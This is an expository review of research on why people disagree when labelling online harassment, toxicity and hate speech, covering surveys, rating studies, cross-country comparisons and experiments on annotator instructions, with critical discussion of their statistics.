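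People who had experienced these behaviours also gave different reasons for them. Among women, 47% thought their gender was a reason, compared with 18% of men, who more often cited their political views. Among Black respondents, 54% cited their race or ethnicity, compared with 17% of White respondents. Recipients may misjudge a sender's motive, but they have usually seen more of the exchange than an annotator has.

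*Beyond Harassment* (2026), a survey of disabled people who use social virtual reality, treats harm as a possible result of harassment rather than part of its definition. Participants define harassment themselves before they describe any incidents. They then report what harm each incident caused, and anyone who reports harassment without harm has to explain why.

### Doubt, blame and missing context

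Someone who tells Pew that an incident was not harassment may have a high threshold for the term. Interviews suggest that people may also talk themselves out of using it. *Classification and Its Consequences for Online Harassment* (Blackwell, Dimond and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with 18 users of HeartMob, a private website where people describe their harassment and volunteers offer help. Eleven had experienced harassment, and seven had joined only to support others. To submit a case, a user picks the type of harassment and its apparent motive from menus, and a moderator decides whether to approve the case.

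Participants felt validated when HeartMob accepted a case as harassment, but its menus could have the opposite effect on people whose experience did not fit the options. One man lost several job opportunities and spent thousands of dollars trying to clear his record after a former associate posted defamatory claims about him. He struggled to find the right checkbox and concluded that other people probably wouldn't define his case as online harassment. He also thought that gay and lesbian users deserved help more than he did.

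Another participant's former partner built a website suggesting that she had taken part in prostitution and sent it to more than 300 of her friends, relatives, colleagues and clients. At one point there were fourteen such sites. That seemed like a lot to her until she read other people's stories on HeartMob and decided that "it could be a lot worse". Comparing her case with others changed how severe it seemed to her, and annotators might likewise judge a mild message less severe after reading forty vicious ones.

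Blackwell and colleagues also found that people took a platform's decision about whether a post broke its rules as a judgement on their experience. One writer spent several hours reporting tweets and estimated that the company treated fewer than 10% of them as threatening. She was frightened by how much abuse the rules allowed, including a message that told her to shut up and called her a whore but made no threat. A moderator could have applied the rules correctly and still given her the impression that the company did not think she was being harassed.

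These interviews cannot show how common self-doubt is, because Blackwell and colleagues recruited volunteers from a single website. Nearly all the volunteers were white, none were transgender, and one of the researchers had helped design the site. But a few detailed cases show that a targeted person's "no" is sometimes a poor guide to what happened. Replacing the majority vote with the targeted person's own answer would solve some problems, but the label would then depend on an answer that is sometimes unreliable.

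In *Online Harassment and Content Moderation*, Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues (2018) studied blocklists, which let a Twitter user block thousands of accounts at once. They interviewed 14 people who subscribed to blocklists and 14 people blocked by a list aimed at GamerGate supporters. Early on, that list's software added anyone who followed more than two of a handful of prominent GamerGate accounts, regardless of what they had said.

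Participants' examples of harassment ranged from death threats to a spoiler for a *Star Wars* film. One blocklist subscriber had started taking antidepressants to cope with the abuse, and said she could not forget the violent doctored photographs she had found of herself. Several of the blocked people thought online harassment was not a serious problem because anyone can block or mute a nuisance. One, a gay rights activist in Italy, contrasted it with the physical danger he had seen others face. Some also believed their opponents deliberately described political disagreement as harassment. The two groups were not simply victims and culprits, though. One woman said many users had harassed her as a "gender traitor" after the list blocked her.

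Some of this disagreement may come less from values than from what each person has seen. Jhaver and colleagues describe "dogpiling", in which many people send messages to one person, as with Julie's sixty unkind replies. Perhaps none of the senders intends harassment, but the recipient still feels vulnerable.

Jhaver and colleagues did not check their participants' messages, so they could not tell whose account was more accurate. Twelve of the 14 blocked people were men, compared with seven of the 14 subscribers. The two groups also tended to hold different political views, and they described different incidents. Separating the effect of a person's role from these differences requires labels from people involved in the same incident, which some controlled studies have collected.

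### Other countries

A global platform usually applies one set of rules to people who rank harms differently. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content, including harassment. Participants imagined seeing an example, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects. They said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers rescaled the two amounts to allow for different currencies and ideas of money, then used their average to rank the types of content in each country.

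No two countries had the same ranking. For 18 of the 66 types, the highest and lowest placings were at least 33 places apart. Participants in Turkey ranked harassment as relatively severe. Participants in Egypt ranked it lower, but placed more weight than others on sexual images shared without consent. Because the survey measured how severe participants considered each category, an Egyptian and a Turkish participant could agree on whether a message was harassment and still disagree about how severe it was.

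Jiang and colleagues found that countries agreed more about the worst and mildest content than about the content in between. Smith and Duggan's American respondents showed a similar pattern, but rankings produce some of this pattern automatically. Content can only rank near the top overall if most countries rank it there, while content can end up in the middle because some countries rank it high and others rank it low. Items in the middle also had similar severity scores, and each country supplied only about 100 ratings for each type of content, so a little noise could move these items many places.

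In *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues (2023) asked 3,993 people directly about harassment. The participants came from 13 countries and a group of Caribbean islands, treated as a fourteenth country. They imagined being targeted in four situations. For each, they rated from 1 to 5 their concern for their psychological wellbeing, personal safety and family reputation, and whether they would consider it sexual harassment. The average ratings across these questions were 4.20 for taking and sharing sexual photographs without permission, 3.42 for malicious rumours, 3.20 for malicious messages from fake accounts and 2.93 for insults.

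Average ratings ran from 2.79 in the United States to 3.98 in Colombia. Schoenebeck and colleagues advise substantial caution in comparing particular countries, because translation and habits of answering surveys may have affected the scores. They also recruited Americans through one survey company, used a different company in most other countries and found participants themselves in Mongolia and the Caribbean. Some of the gap between Americans and everyone else could therefore come from differences between survey panels.

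Two results depend less on such comparisons. Women expected more harm than men in all sixteen combinations of situation and harm. A participant's country predicted the ratings better than any other measured characteristic, including gender and trust in other people, but it explained at most 18% of the variation in any combination. Most of the disagreement was among people in the same country, so a platform that trained a separate classifier for each country would still have to decide how to handle that disagreement.

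Higher harm ratings did not always go with stronger support for remedies. Russian participants gave some of the lowest harm ratings (2.80) but were among the strongest supporters of remedies (4.03 out of 5). Pakistani participants gave higher harm ratings (3.36) but supported remedies the least (3.40). Overall, people most wanted the site to remove the content or ban the sender. *Drawing From Justice Theories to Support Targets of Online Harassment* (Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura, 2021) had also found that a sample of 573 Americans supported removal, bans and apologies but disliked mediation. In the international survey, participants in most other countries were more favourable than Americans to payment, public apologies and revealing the sender's identity. A classifier's score mostly helps a company decide whether to hide or remove something, so it is of little use to a person who wants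 an apology.

Both international surveys used short descriptions rather than actual posts. *Harmless Cursing or Hateful Comments* (Hofhuis, 2020) tested ten social media posts and still found that perceptions differed between the United States and Europe, and also within Europe. The study measured hate speech and profanity, so it cannot show that the same countries would disagree about harassment, but it suggests that national differences persist when people can read the post.

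### Changes over time

Judgements about online conduct can also shift within one country in a few years. Pew has asked Americans three times whether publicly calling out others for possibly offensive posts is more likely to hold people accountable or to punish people who did not deserve it. A call-out can start the kind of pile-on that Julie faced, and someone who sees the call-out as fair punishment may be slower to call the replies harassment, although the question does not mention harassment.

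The share of Republicans and people leaning Republican who chose accountability rose from 34% in 2022 to 56% in September 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, more Republicans now say calling people out*. Among Democrats, it fell from 75% in 2020 to 65% in 2022 and 59% in 2025, so the gap between the parties narrowed from 31 points in 2022 to 3 in 2025. Pew carried out the latest survey a few weeks after the murder of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk, so the Republican shift may partly reflect that event and may not last.

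The national figure barely changed, from 58% in 2020 to 56% in 2025, so a developer who compared only those totals would not have noticed that a model using an annotator's party to predict the answer had become badly outdated.

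## Rating studies: how identity and experience relate to judgements

In a rating study, annotators read actual messages, whereas the people who read about Julie in the Pew survey had to imagine what the unkind messages said. Researchers then compare the annotators' answers with what the annotators report about themselves. Most of these studies asked about toxicity, offensiveness or hate speech. The study closest to harassment, which used sexist tweets sent to public figures, had only 109 annotators.

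### Five ratings for each comment

Kumar and colleagues ran by far the largest of these studies. They recruited 17,280 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and paid them a dollar to rate twenty comments. Annotators rated how toxic they personally found each comment, on a five-level scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". If they saw any toxicity, they ticked the reasons, such as an insult or a threat. Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings, which makes about 538,000 in total. Twenty ratings from each annotator would make only about 346,000, so some people must have done the task more than once.

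All five annotators gave the same rating to only 15% of comments, and nearly all of those were rated "not at all toxic". That was the median rating for 53% of comments, and annotators were unanimous on 28% of these, or about 15% of the dataset. They almost never all agreed on comments with a higher median rating. For example, when one Twitter user called another "a weirdo making memes online all day", two annotators found the comment very toxic, one moderately, one slightly and one not at all.

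Much of the disagreement was mild. Kumar and colleagues scored the five levels from 0 to 4 and measured disagreement by the variance of the ratings. The median variance was 0.8, as when four annotators find a comment harmless and one finds it moderately toxic. For 7.5% of comments the variance was 3 or more, which they describe as widespread disagreement. But one "extremely toxic" rating against four "not at all toxic" ratings gives a variance of 3.2, so some of these comments may have had a single unusual or careless annotator. With only five ratings per comment, it is hard to tell one such annotator from a divided public.

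Raters would also disagree less about ordinary traffic, since Kumar and colleagues oversampled contested comments. Half the dataset came from a range of Perspective API scores in which pilot annotators agreed roughly two-thirds of the time, and only 5% came from the lowest range, where they agreed 90% of the time.

Annotators who agreed that a comment was toxic rarely agreed on why. When all five saw some toxicity, they ticked exactly the same reasons for just 0.4% of comments. This is a strict measure because annotators could tick several reasons and had to match on all of them, but their kappa was also low. Annotators said they would not want to see the comment in only 37% of the cases where they had rated it at least slightly toxic.

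### Who calls more comments toxic

To find out which annotators were more likely to call a comment toxic, Kumar and colleagues counted "moderately toxic" or worse as a yes and fitted a logistic regression. This estimates how the probability of a yes varies with one characteristic when the others stay the same:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Here *p* is the probability that an annotator calls a random comment toxic, and each *x* is 1 if the annotator has a particular characteristic and 0 if not. The odds of a toxic rating are *p*/(1 − *p*). Having a characteristic with coefficient *β* multiplies those odds by *e* to the power of *β*, which is called the odds ratio. For LGBTQ+ annotators, *β* was 0.497, so the odds ratio was 1.64.

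Converting an odds ratio to a probability requires the comparison group's rate, which Kumar and colleagues did not publish. Suppose that annotators who are not LGBTQ+ call 25% of comments toxic. Their odds are 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.64 gives odds of 0.55 for LGBTQ+ annotators, which is a probability of 0.55/1.55, or about 35%. The last column below shows the same calculation for other characteristics, assuming 25% for each comparison group.

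| Annotator | Compared with | Odds ratio | Comments called toxic, if the comparison group's share is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 38% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 35% |
| Has personally been the target of similar comments | Has not | 1.48 | 33% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 31% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 29% |
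| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 27% |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 | 24% |
| Has seen similar comments | Has not | 0.78 | 21% |
| Holds the sender most responsible for dealing with toxic comments | Holds bystanders most responsible | 0.62 | 17% |

Having received abuse is associated with flagging more comments, and having witnessed it with flagging fewer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that annotators who have received abuse empathise with other potential targets, while those who have only witnessed it become desensitised. But anyone who has received such comments has presumably seen them too, so both odds ratios apply to that person. Their product is 1.16, which corresponds to flagging about 28% of comments on the same assumption. People who have been targeted therefore flag noticeably more than people who have only witnessed abuse (21%) but only slightly more than people who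 report neither experience (25%).

The order of the questions weakens even this result. Annotators rated their twenty comments first and then said whether they had ever seen comments like them or been the target of any. Someone who has just called eight comments toxic may find it easier to remember receiving one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the rating task may have influenced the answers, so part of the association could exist because the ratings affected what experience people reported.

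Kumar and colleagues conclude that gender made no significant difference. Their full results give a *p*-value of 0.001 for women, but the estimated gap is only about one comment in a hundred, and a sample this large can make a trivial gap statistically significant. In Smith and Duggan's survey, by contrast, the gap between women and men over the unkind messages sent to Julie corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.9. The two studies are compatible if women are no more likely than men to find a random comment toxic but are more likely to see harassment when strangers target a particular woman.

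Before rating any comments, annotators said who was most responsible for dealing with toxic ones. Those who chose the sender were much less likely to call comments toxic than those who chose bystanders, and this gap was about as large as the one between LGBTQ+ annotators and others. Political affiliation made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.02 for conservatives compared with liberals.

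Because annotators saw no context, they sometimes had to guess whether a comment was a joke or an attack, and someone who has received a lot of abuse may guess differently from someone who has not. Some of the odds ratios may therefore reflect different guesses about the context more than different standards for judging comments.

The regression also averages over all kinds of comments. Religious annotators and LGBTQ+ annotators both flagged comments more often than their comparison groups, but they may not have flagged the same ones. Testing this requires a study that sorts comments by content.

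### Beliefs and the content of the post

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues chose fifteen posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing that insulted no group. They had 641 American annotators rate how offensive and how racist each post was, then answer questionnaires about their beliefs.

Annotators' beliefs were more closely related to their ratings of anti-Black posts than their demographics were. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals (−0.44). Black annotators found the posts only slightly more offensive than white annotators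 did (an average of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59), and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

The racist-beliefs result is partly circular. One of the posts was "I don't get government benefits just for being white", and somebody who denies in a questionnaire that racial inequality exists is unlikely to find that sentence racist. Still, the result supports Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument that some annotators will not call a statement racist if they agree with it, and it is evidence against treating every disagreement over prejudice as a difference of taste.

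The pattern reversed for posts in African American English. Conservative annotators and those with higher scores for racist beliefs were more likely to rate these posts as toxic, though a typical post only said that there is no problem in cutting people off. Conservatives and traditionalists also objected more to swearing. Because conservatives object more to some comments and less to others, a regression like Kumar and colleagues' could show almost no political difference.

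Sap and colleagues then repeated the exercise under conditions closer to ordinary labelling. 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. Annotators' racist beliefs and their belief that hate speech is harmful were still related to how they rated anti-Black posts, but their politics, gender and race were no longer clearly related.

Grouping annotators too broadly can hide differences, just as averaging over posts can. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens asked 262 people to rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. The sample matched the American population by sex, age and race. On average, Black annotators rated the same comment about 0.3 points higher than white annotators did, and Hispanic annotators rated it about 0.3 points lower than white annotators did. Kumar and colleagues had put all minorities in one category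 and found only a small effect. If their annotators followed the same pattern, the higher ratings from Black annotators and the lower ratings from Hispanic annotators would have partly cancelled out.

Pei and Jurgens also found no significant difference between women's and men's ratings. The two studies conflict on age. Kumar and colleagues found that adults under 35 were the most likely to call comments toxic, while Pei and Jurgens found the highest offensiveness ratings among people aged 60 to 64. The words "toxic" and "offensive" may mean different things to different generations, but Pei and Jurgens's age result could also be an accident of who took part. Their model accounts for some comments being worse than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others. Each person rated fifty comments, so the model could treat the ratings of two or three strict people in a small age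 group as a hundred or more independent pieces of evidence that the whole group is strict.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the dataset's original scores. White annotators' average ratings correlated more strongly with those scores (0.66) than Black or Asian annotators' did (about 0.4). Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably white. This may be right, but some of the gap would appear even if every group had the same standards. A representative American sample contains many more white people, so their averages draw on more ratings and are less noisy.

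### Sexist abuse and null results

A message aimed at a particular person is closer to harassment than a random comment. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues collected tweets that mentioned one of seven authors, journalists or activists and nobody else. Three researchers, including an expert in anti-discrimination law, settled on labels for 140 tweets, classing 50 as sexist hate speech. Each of the 109 annotators then judged whether fifteen tweets were hate speech. In a second round, they each sorted fifteen others into five kinds of hate speech or none.

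Agreement among annotators was only slightly above chance. In the first round, right-leaning annotators called 41% of tweets hate speech, compared with 29% for left-leaning annotators, which seems to contrast with Sap and colleagues' findings on anti-Black posts. Annotators who scored higher on benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection, also flagged more tweets, so some annotators may have objected to abuse of women for traditional reasons.

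Left-leaning annotators matched the experts on 70% of tweets in the first round, right-leaning annotators on 63% and centrists on 58%. Hettiachchi and colleagues call this agreement "accuracy", although they accept that expert labels are not the truth. The measure also favours people who flag few tweets. The experts judged that 90 of the 140 tweets were not hate speech, so someone who never flagged anything would have matched them about 64% of the time.

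Women flagged more tweets than men did in the first round (42% compared with 31%). In the second round, after annotators read descriptions and examples of each kind of hate speech, the difference was no longer significant. The instructions might have brought women's and men's standards closer together, but the rounds also used different tweets and tasks.

Interviews with nine other Mechanical Turk workers suggest that labels do not always reflect an annotator's own view. Requesters can refuse to pay for work they dislike, and one worker said that "being subjective is a big no-no for me on MTurk". Several followed the instructions even when they disagreed with them. If annotators try to guess what the requester wants, their labels will differ less than their opinions do. Another worker said an answer could depend on their mood that day.

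Other studies have found no link between identity and labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a German study in which 40 women and 40 men judged 400 statements about women and largely agreed, especially on extreme misogyny. A small pilot study by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues on labels for gender-based violence found no link between annotators' social attitudes and their answers.

*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) extended that pilot to 43 British annotators and did find links with attitudes. Annotators who scored high on authoritarianism were more likely to label a post sexist, while those who favoured social hierarchies or were hostile to feminism were less likely to. The authoritarianism result fits what Hettiachchi and colleagues found, because earlier research had tied authoritarianism to benevolent sexism.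 But it is shaky, because annotators with very high authoritarianism scores did not differ significantly from those with moderate ones, and agreement between annotators was almost exactly at chance level.

Gender was not statistically significant in this study after Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues corrected for testing several characteristics at once. They estimated that men had about three times higher odds than women of labelling a post sexist, but with 43 annotators, even a gap that large could be due to chance. The null result is therefore little evidence about whether women and men differ. Kumar and colleagues' estimate, by contrast, is based on thousands of women and thousands of men, and makes a large average difference in toxicity ratings unlikely.

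### How much identity explains

Annotators' characteristics can be associated with their ratings yet explain little of the variation in them. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated how much of the variation in individual ratings could be explained by annotators' recorded characteristics. These included age, gender and race, and in some datasets also attitudes and experiences. Their statistical model separated the effect of these characteristics from that of the text, since ratings also depend on the message.

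| Ratings | Explained by annotators' characteristics | Explained by the text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Toxicity, Sap and colleagues | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Offensiveness, Pei and Jurgens | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |

For comparison, similar information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted for president in 2012.

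The correlation of −0.57 implies that racist beliefs alone explain about a third of the variation, far more than the 4.5% Hu and Collier found in Sap and colleagues' data, because the two figures are based on different ratings. The correlation used each person's average rating of five anti-Black posts, hand-picked from a larger and more mixed set, whereas Hu and Collier analysed single ratings from the larger set. Averaging removes much of the random variation in single answers, and the five posts were ones where racist beliefs matter to the rating.

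Their model probably understates the role of identity and belief. It assumes that a characteristic shifts ratings by the same amount for every text, so if conservatives rate anti-Black posts lower and swearing higher, the two effects offset each other. Some of the unexplained variation also comes from annotators' inconsistency rather than sincere disagreement, and no description of a person could predict that part. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites evidence from four labelling tasks that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time.

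Inferring what an individual will do from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 100 LGBTQ+ annotators and 100 others read the reply "People like you should stay off the internet", and 35 of the LGBTQ+ annotators and 25 of the others call it toxic. The groups differ by ten percentage points, but the best guess for any individual is still "not toxic", because most people in both groups gave that answer. That guess is right for 140 of the 200 people, and knowing a person's group does not improve it. Group membership explains only about 1% of the variation in answers.

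Using ratings from 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' annotators, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* whether information about annotators' demographic groups helps a model predict their ratings. They trained a model with a separate component for each annotator to learn that person's habits, then added components shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned people to groups at random. For women, the model's average F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. The differences were not significant for any group.

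This test makes it hard for group membership to improve predictions, because the model had already learned from other ratings by the same person. Knowing that an annotator is gay may add little when the training data includes that annotator's ratings of fifteen other comments, but it could still help predict the ratings of someone who isn't in the training data.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) therefore included strangers. It used five datasets, among them Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings and part of DICES, a dataset in which 104 people judged the safety of 350 conversations between people and AI systems. DICES does not measure harassment, but it has about a hundred judgements per conversation, compared with five per comment in Kumar and colleagues' data. Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to predict an annotator's rating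 from the text alone or from the text plus either the annotator's ID number or their age, gender, race and education.

For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, demographic information improved predictions somewhat, and the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID number alone. For new annotators, demographic information barely improved predictions over the text alone.

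Orlikowski and colleagues found that when giving a model annotators' characteristics improved its predictions for familiar annotators, the improvement came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If a dataset contains only one Black woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, her description identifies her as well as an ID number would, so the model can learn her personal rating habits. There was no consistent gain for common combinations.

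These results apply to the characteristics the researchers tested. The 2025 study included only American annotators and left out religion, sexual orientation and experience of abuse, which had some of the larger odds ratios in Kumar and colleagues' regression. Orlikowski and colleagues also note an opposite result from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), who used a different model and predicted individual ratings better from demographic information than from ID numbers. Most other evidence, however, suggests that individual differences matter more than group differences. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study of annotators from 50 countries whose ratings of hateful comments varied more between individuals than between countries. Schoenebeck and colleagues found a similar pattern for perceived harm. Kumar and colleagues improved predictions far more by adjusting a classifier to each person than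 by adjusting it to each demographic group.

The group difference can still do harm even though group membership predicts individual judgements poorly, because a majority vote can enlarge it. In the example above, a majority of five randomly chosen LGBTQ+ annotators would label the reply toxic about 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for five of the other annotators. A difference of ten percentage points in opinion therefore more than doubles the chance that the reply enters the dataset as toxic.

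## Controlled comparisons: changing who labels, the instructions and the context

LGBTQ+ annotators may call more comments toxic because of their experiences, or because they differ from other annotators in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from a rating study. They can get better evidence about causes by keeping the messages the same and changing one part of the procedure, such as the instructions or how much of the conversation annotators see. If they also randomly assign annotators to the versions, a large difference in the labels almost certainly comes from the change. But researchers cannot randomly assign sexual orientation or a history of being bullied, so comparisons between groups defined by such traits remain observational even when every group labels the same messages.

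Only one of the studies below, an experiment on instructions, reports assigning annotators at random. Most of the studies measured hate speech, toxicity or offensiveness. In the one closest to harassment, annotators judged whether a post was about bullying.

### Authors and readers of the same post

Kim, Razi and colleagues, in *You Don't Know How I Feel*, compared the labels that "insiders" and "outsiders" gave to 2,000 posts from TalkLife, a peer-support platform whose users are mostly aged 15 to 24. The insiders were the people who wrote the posts. TalkLife asks users to file each post under one of more than thirty categories, and Kim and colleagues treated a choice of "Bullying" as the author's own label. They sampled 1,200 posts from that category and 800 from Mental Health, Family, Friends and Relationships, leaving out any that contained the word "bully". The outsiders, five students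 who had experienced bullying or seen accounts of it, sorted the same posts into the same five categories.

At first, at least four of the five students chose Bullying for only 267 posts, and two or three chose it for another 352. The students spent two hours discussing those 352 posts and wrote a rulebook. They then counted 535 posts as bullying, and their kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Although they now agreed well with one another, they disagreed with the authors, who had labeled 1,200 posts Bullying. The students left out at least 665 of those.

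Authors know things about their posts that readers don't. In one post, the author protests that wearing a short skirt does not invite anybody to touch you. It reads like general advice, but the author filed it under Bullying, perhaps because of something that had happened to them. Part of the gap may have other causes. The students had to answer no if they were unsure, but the authors had no such rule. Authors could also pick only one category, so a teenager whose brother bullies her might have filed her post under Family. The posts mostly describe bullying, online or offline, rather than being abusive messages themselves. The study therefore measures how often readers recognise someone's account of being bullied, which may differ from how often they recognise an abusive message.

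Kim and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new posts, half of which their authors had filed under Bullying. On average, the type of model they preferred for the authors' labels found 72% of those posts, with a precision of 62%. The one they preferred for the students' labels found only 29%, with a precision of 80%. Overall accuracy was almost the same (62% and 60%), even though the test treated the authors' labels as correct, which favours a model trained on them. The models differed mainly in how readily they flagged a post. Kim and colleagues also trained a neural network, and its ROC AUC was 0.64 with either set of labels, so it ranked the posts about equally well. A platform with only outsiders' labels could probably close much of the gap in recall by lowering its threshold for flagging posts, but it would lose some precision.

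Kim and colleagues suggest choosing between the two kinds of label by how much harm each mistake would do. A support service that overlooks a bullied teenager does more harm than one that offers help to somebody who doesn't need it. On a gaming site where teenagers swear constantly, removing a player by mistake may be worse.

### Annotators chosen for their identity

Platforms can rarely ask the targeted person about every message, so some researchers recruit annotators who belong to the group a message discusses. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues compared an African American pool, an LGBTQ pool and a control pool whose members were neither. All were Americans aged 18 to 35. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, producing 382,500 sets of ratings. A third of the comments mentioned African American people, a third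 mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest were chosen without regard to either group. The odds ratios below compare the African American and LGBTQ pools with the control pool, so a figure above 1 means that the pool applied the label more readily than the control pool did.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
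| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Apart from threats, these differences are tiny. If the control pool called 25% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.04 would mean about 26% for the LGBTQ pool. Kumar and colleagues found a much larger odds ratio of 1.64 for LGBTQ+ annotators. Recruitment may explain some of the contrast. The company that supplied Goyal's annotators gave candidates fifty test questions with set answers, required them to get at least 75% right and chose the highest scorers. This probably made the pools more alike before rating began.

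The small average differences also hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the specialised pool was stricter in about half of those cases. One commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and his victims white. All five African American annotators called this toxic, and none of the control annotators did. Another commenter predicted sarcastically that a man who had shot two police officers would be called "mentally ill" rather than a terrorist because he was white. All five control annotators called this toxic, and none of the African American annotators did. The first case fits Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument that some annotators recognise a stereotype that others miss.

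But these examples come from the hundred or so comments with the largest gaps, and chance produces some large gaps. Suppose that 40% of people in every pool would call a comment "toxic" and 60% would call it "not toxic", two points away on the scale. The average ratings of two groups of five would still differ by at least one point about 10% of the time. Most comments are less divisive, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 12%, but it could explain a large part. Goyal and colleagues could have measured that part by comparing two control pools with each other.

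They also trained a classifier on each pool's ratings. The LGBTQ pool's classifier did best on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech (ROC AUC 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool's), but worst on a large set of news comments (0.87, compared with 0.90). Other annotators had labelled those test sets, so the results partly reflect how closely each pool agreed with those annotators.

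A platform that relies on specialised pools also has to assume that members of a group would give roughly the same answers. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with reclaimed slurs, words long used against a group that some of its members now use with pride or affection. They chose 300 posts, 100 each for a racist, a homophobic and a sexist slur. Each of the 21 annotators belonged to the community that the slur insults.

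Agreement was low on every question. Chance and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. The highest value was 0.33, for whether a post used the sexist slur in a derogatory way. Alpha ranged from 0.05 to 0.18 for whether and how a post reclaimed the slur. In interviews with seven of the annotators, Chance and colleagues found that people's upbringing and personal history with a word affected how they read it.

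Some of this disagreement came from missing information. One person took a joke about women wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some posts used the homophobic slur in its British sense of a cigarette, and some used the sexist slur to refer to an actual dog. The annotators had no training. Chance and colleagues recruited them through networks for AI researchers, so they are an unusual sample of their communities. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot establish whether insiders disagree more or less than other people. Its results show that even annotators recruited from the right community may not give a developer one clear answer.

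Annotators in the study also said twice whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author did not. For the racist and homophobic slurs, they tended to want fewer posts reported if the author belonged. Differences between annotators can't explain this, because the same people judged the same words, though putting the two questions side by side may have encouraged different answers. A classifier that uses only the text has to give both cases the same score. For the racist slur, the average gap between Perspective API's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author belonged to the group.

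Annotators still disagreed about which posts to report when they were told whether to suppose the author belonged to the targeted group. Alpha for reporting was between 0.17 and 0.20 when the author was a member. When the author was an outsider, it was about 0.25 for the homophobic and sexist slurs but −0.06 for the racist one. The negative value may be misleading because, if nearly everyone wants nearly every post reported, chance agreement is so high that a few dissenting answers can push alpha to zero.

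### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Some annotators in these studies may have disagreed because they were answering different questions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should decide in advance which question they want answered. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view, as in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a written rule regardless of their own view. Röttger and colleagues think that most developers have not deliberately chosen either approach, and that the resulting datasets neither record a range of beliefs nor apply any one belief consistently.

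One study compared personal opinion with set criteria by randomly assigning 60 British-based Mechanical Turk workers to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All the groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, disregarding what others might think. The second used detailed guidelines to say whether it met the criteria for hate speech, disregarding their own feelings. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to one.

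| Instructions | How often two annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because assignment was random, the detailed guidelines almost certainly caused the higher agreement. Judging by the figures, annotators with these guidelines would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance, compared with 67% for those who gave personal views, so the higher agreement did not come from giving nearly every tweet the same answer. The short definition did not increase agreement. Annotators who had it disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave personal views, which suggests that they relied on their own opinions. Annotators for many datasets get little more than a definition of this kind.

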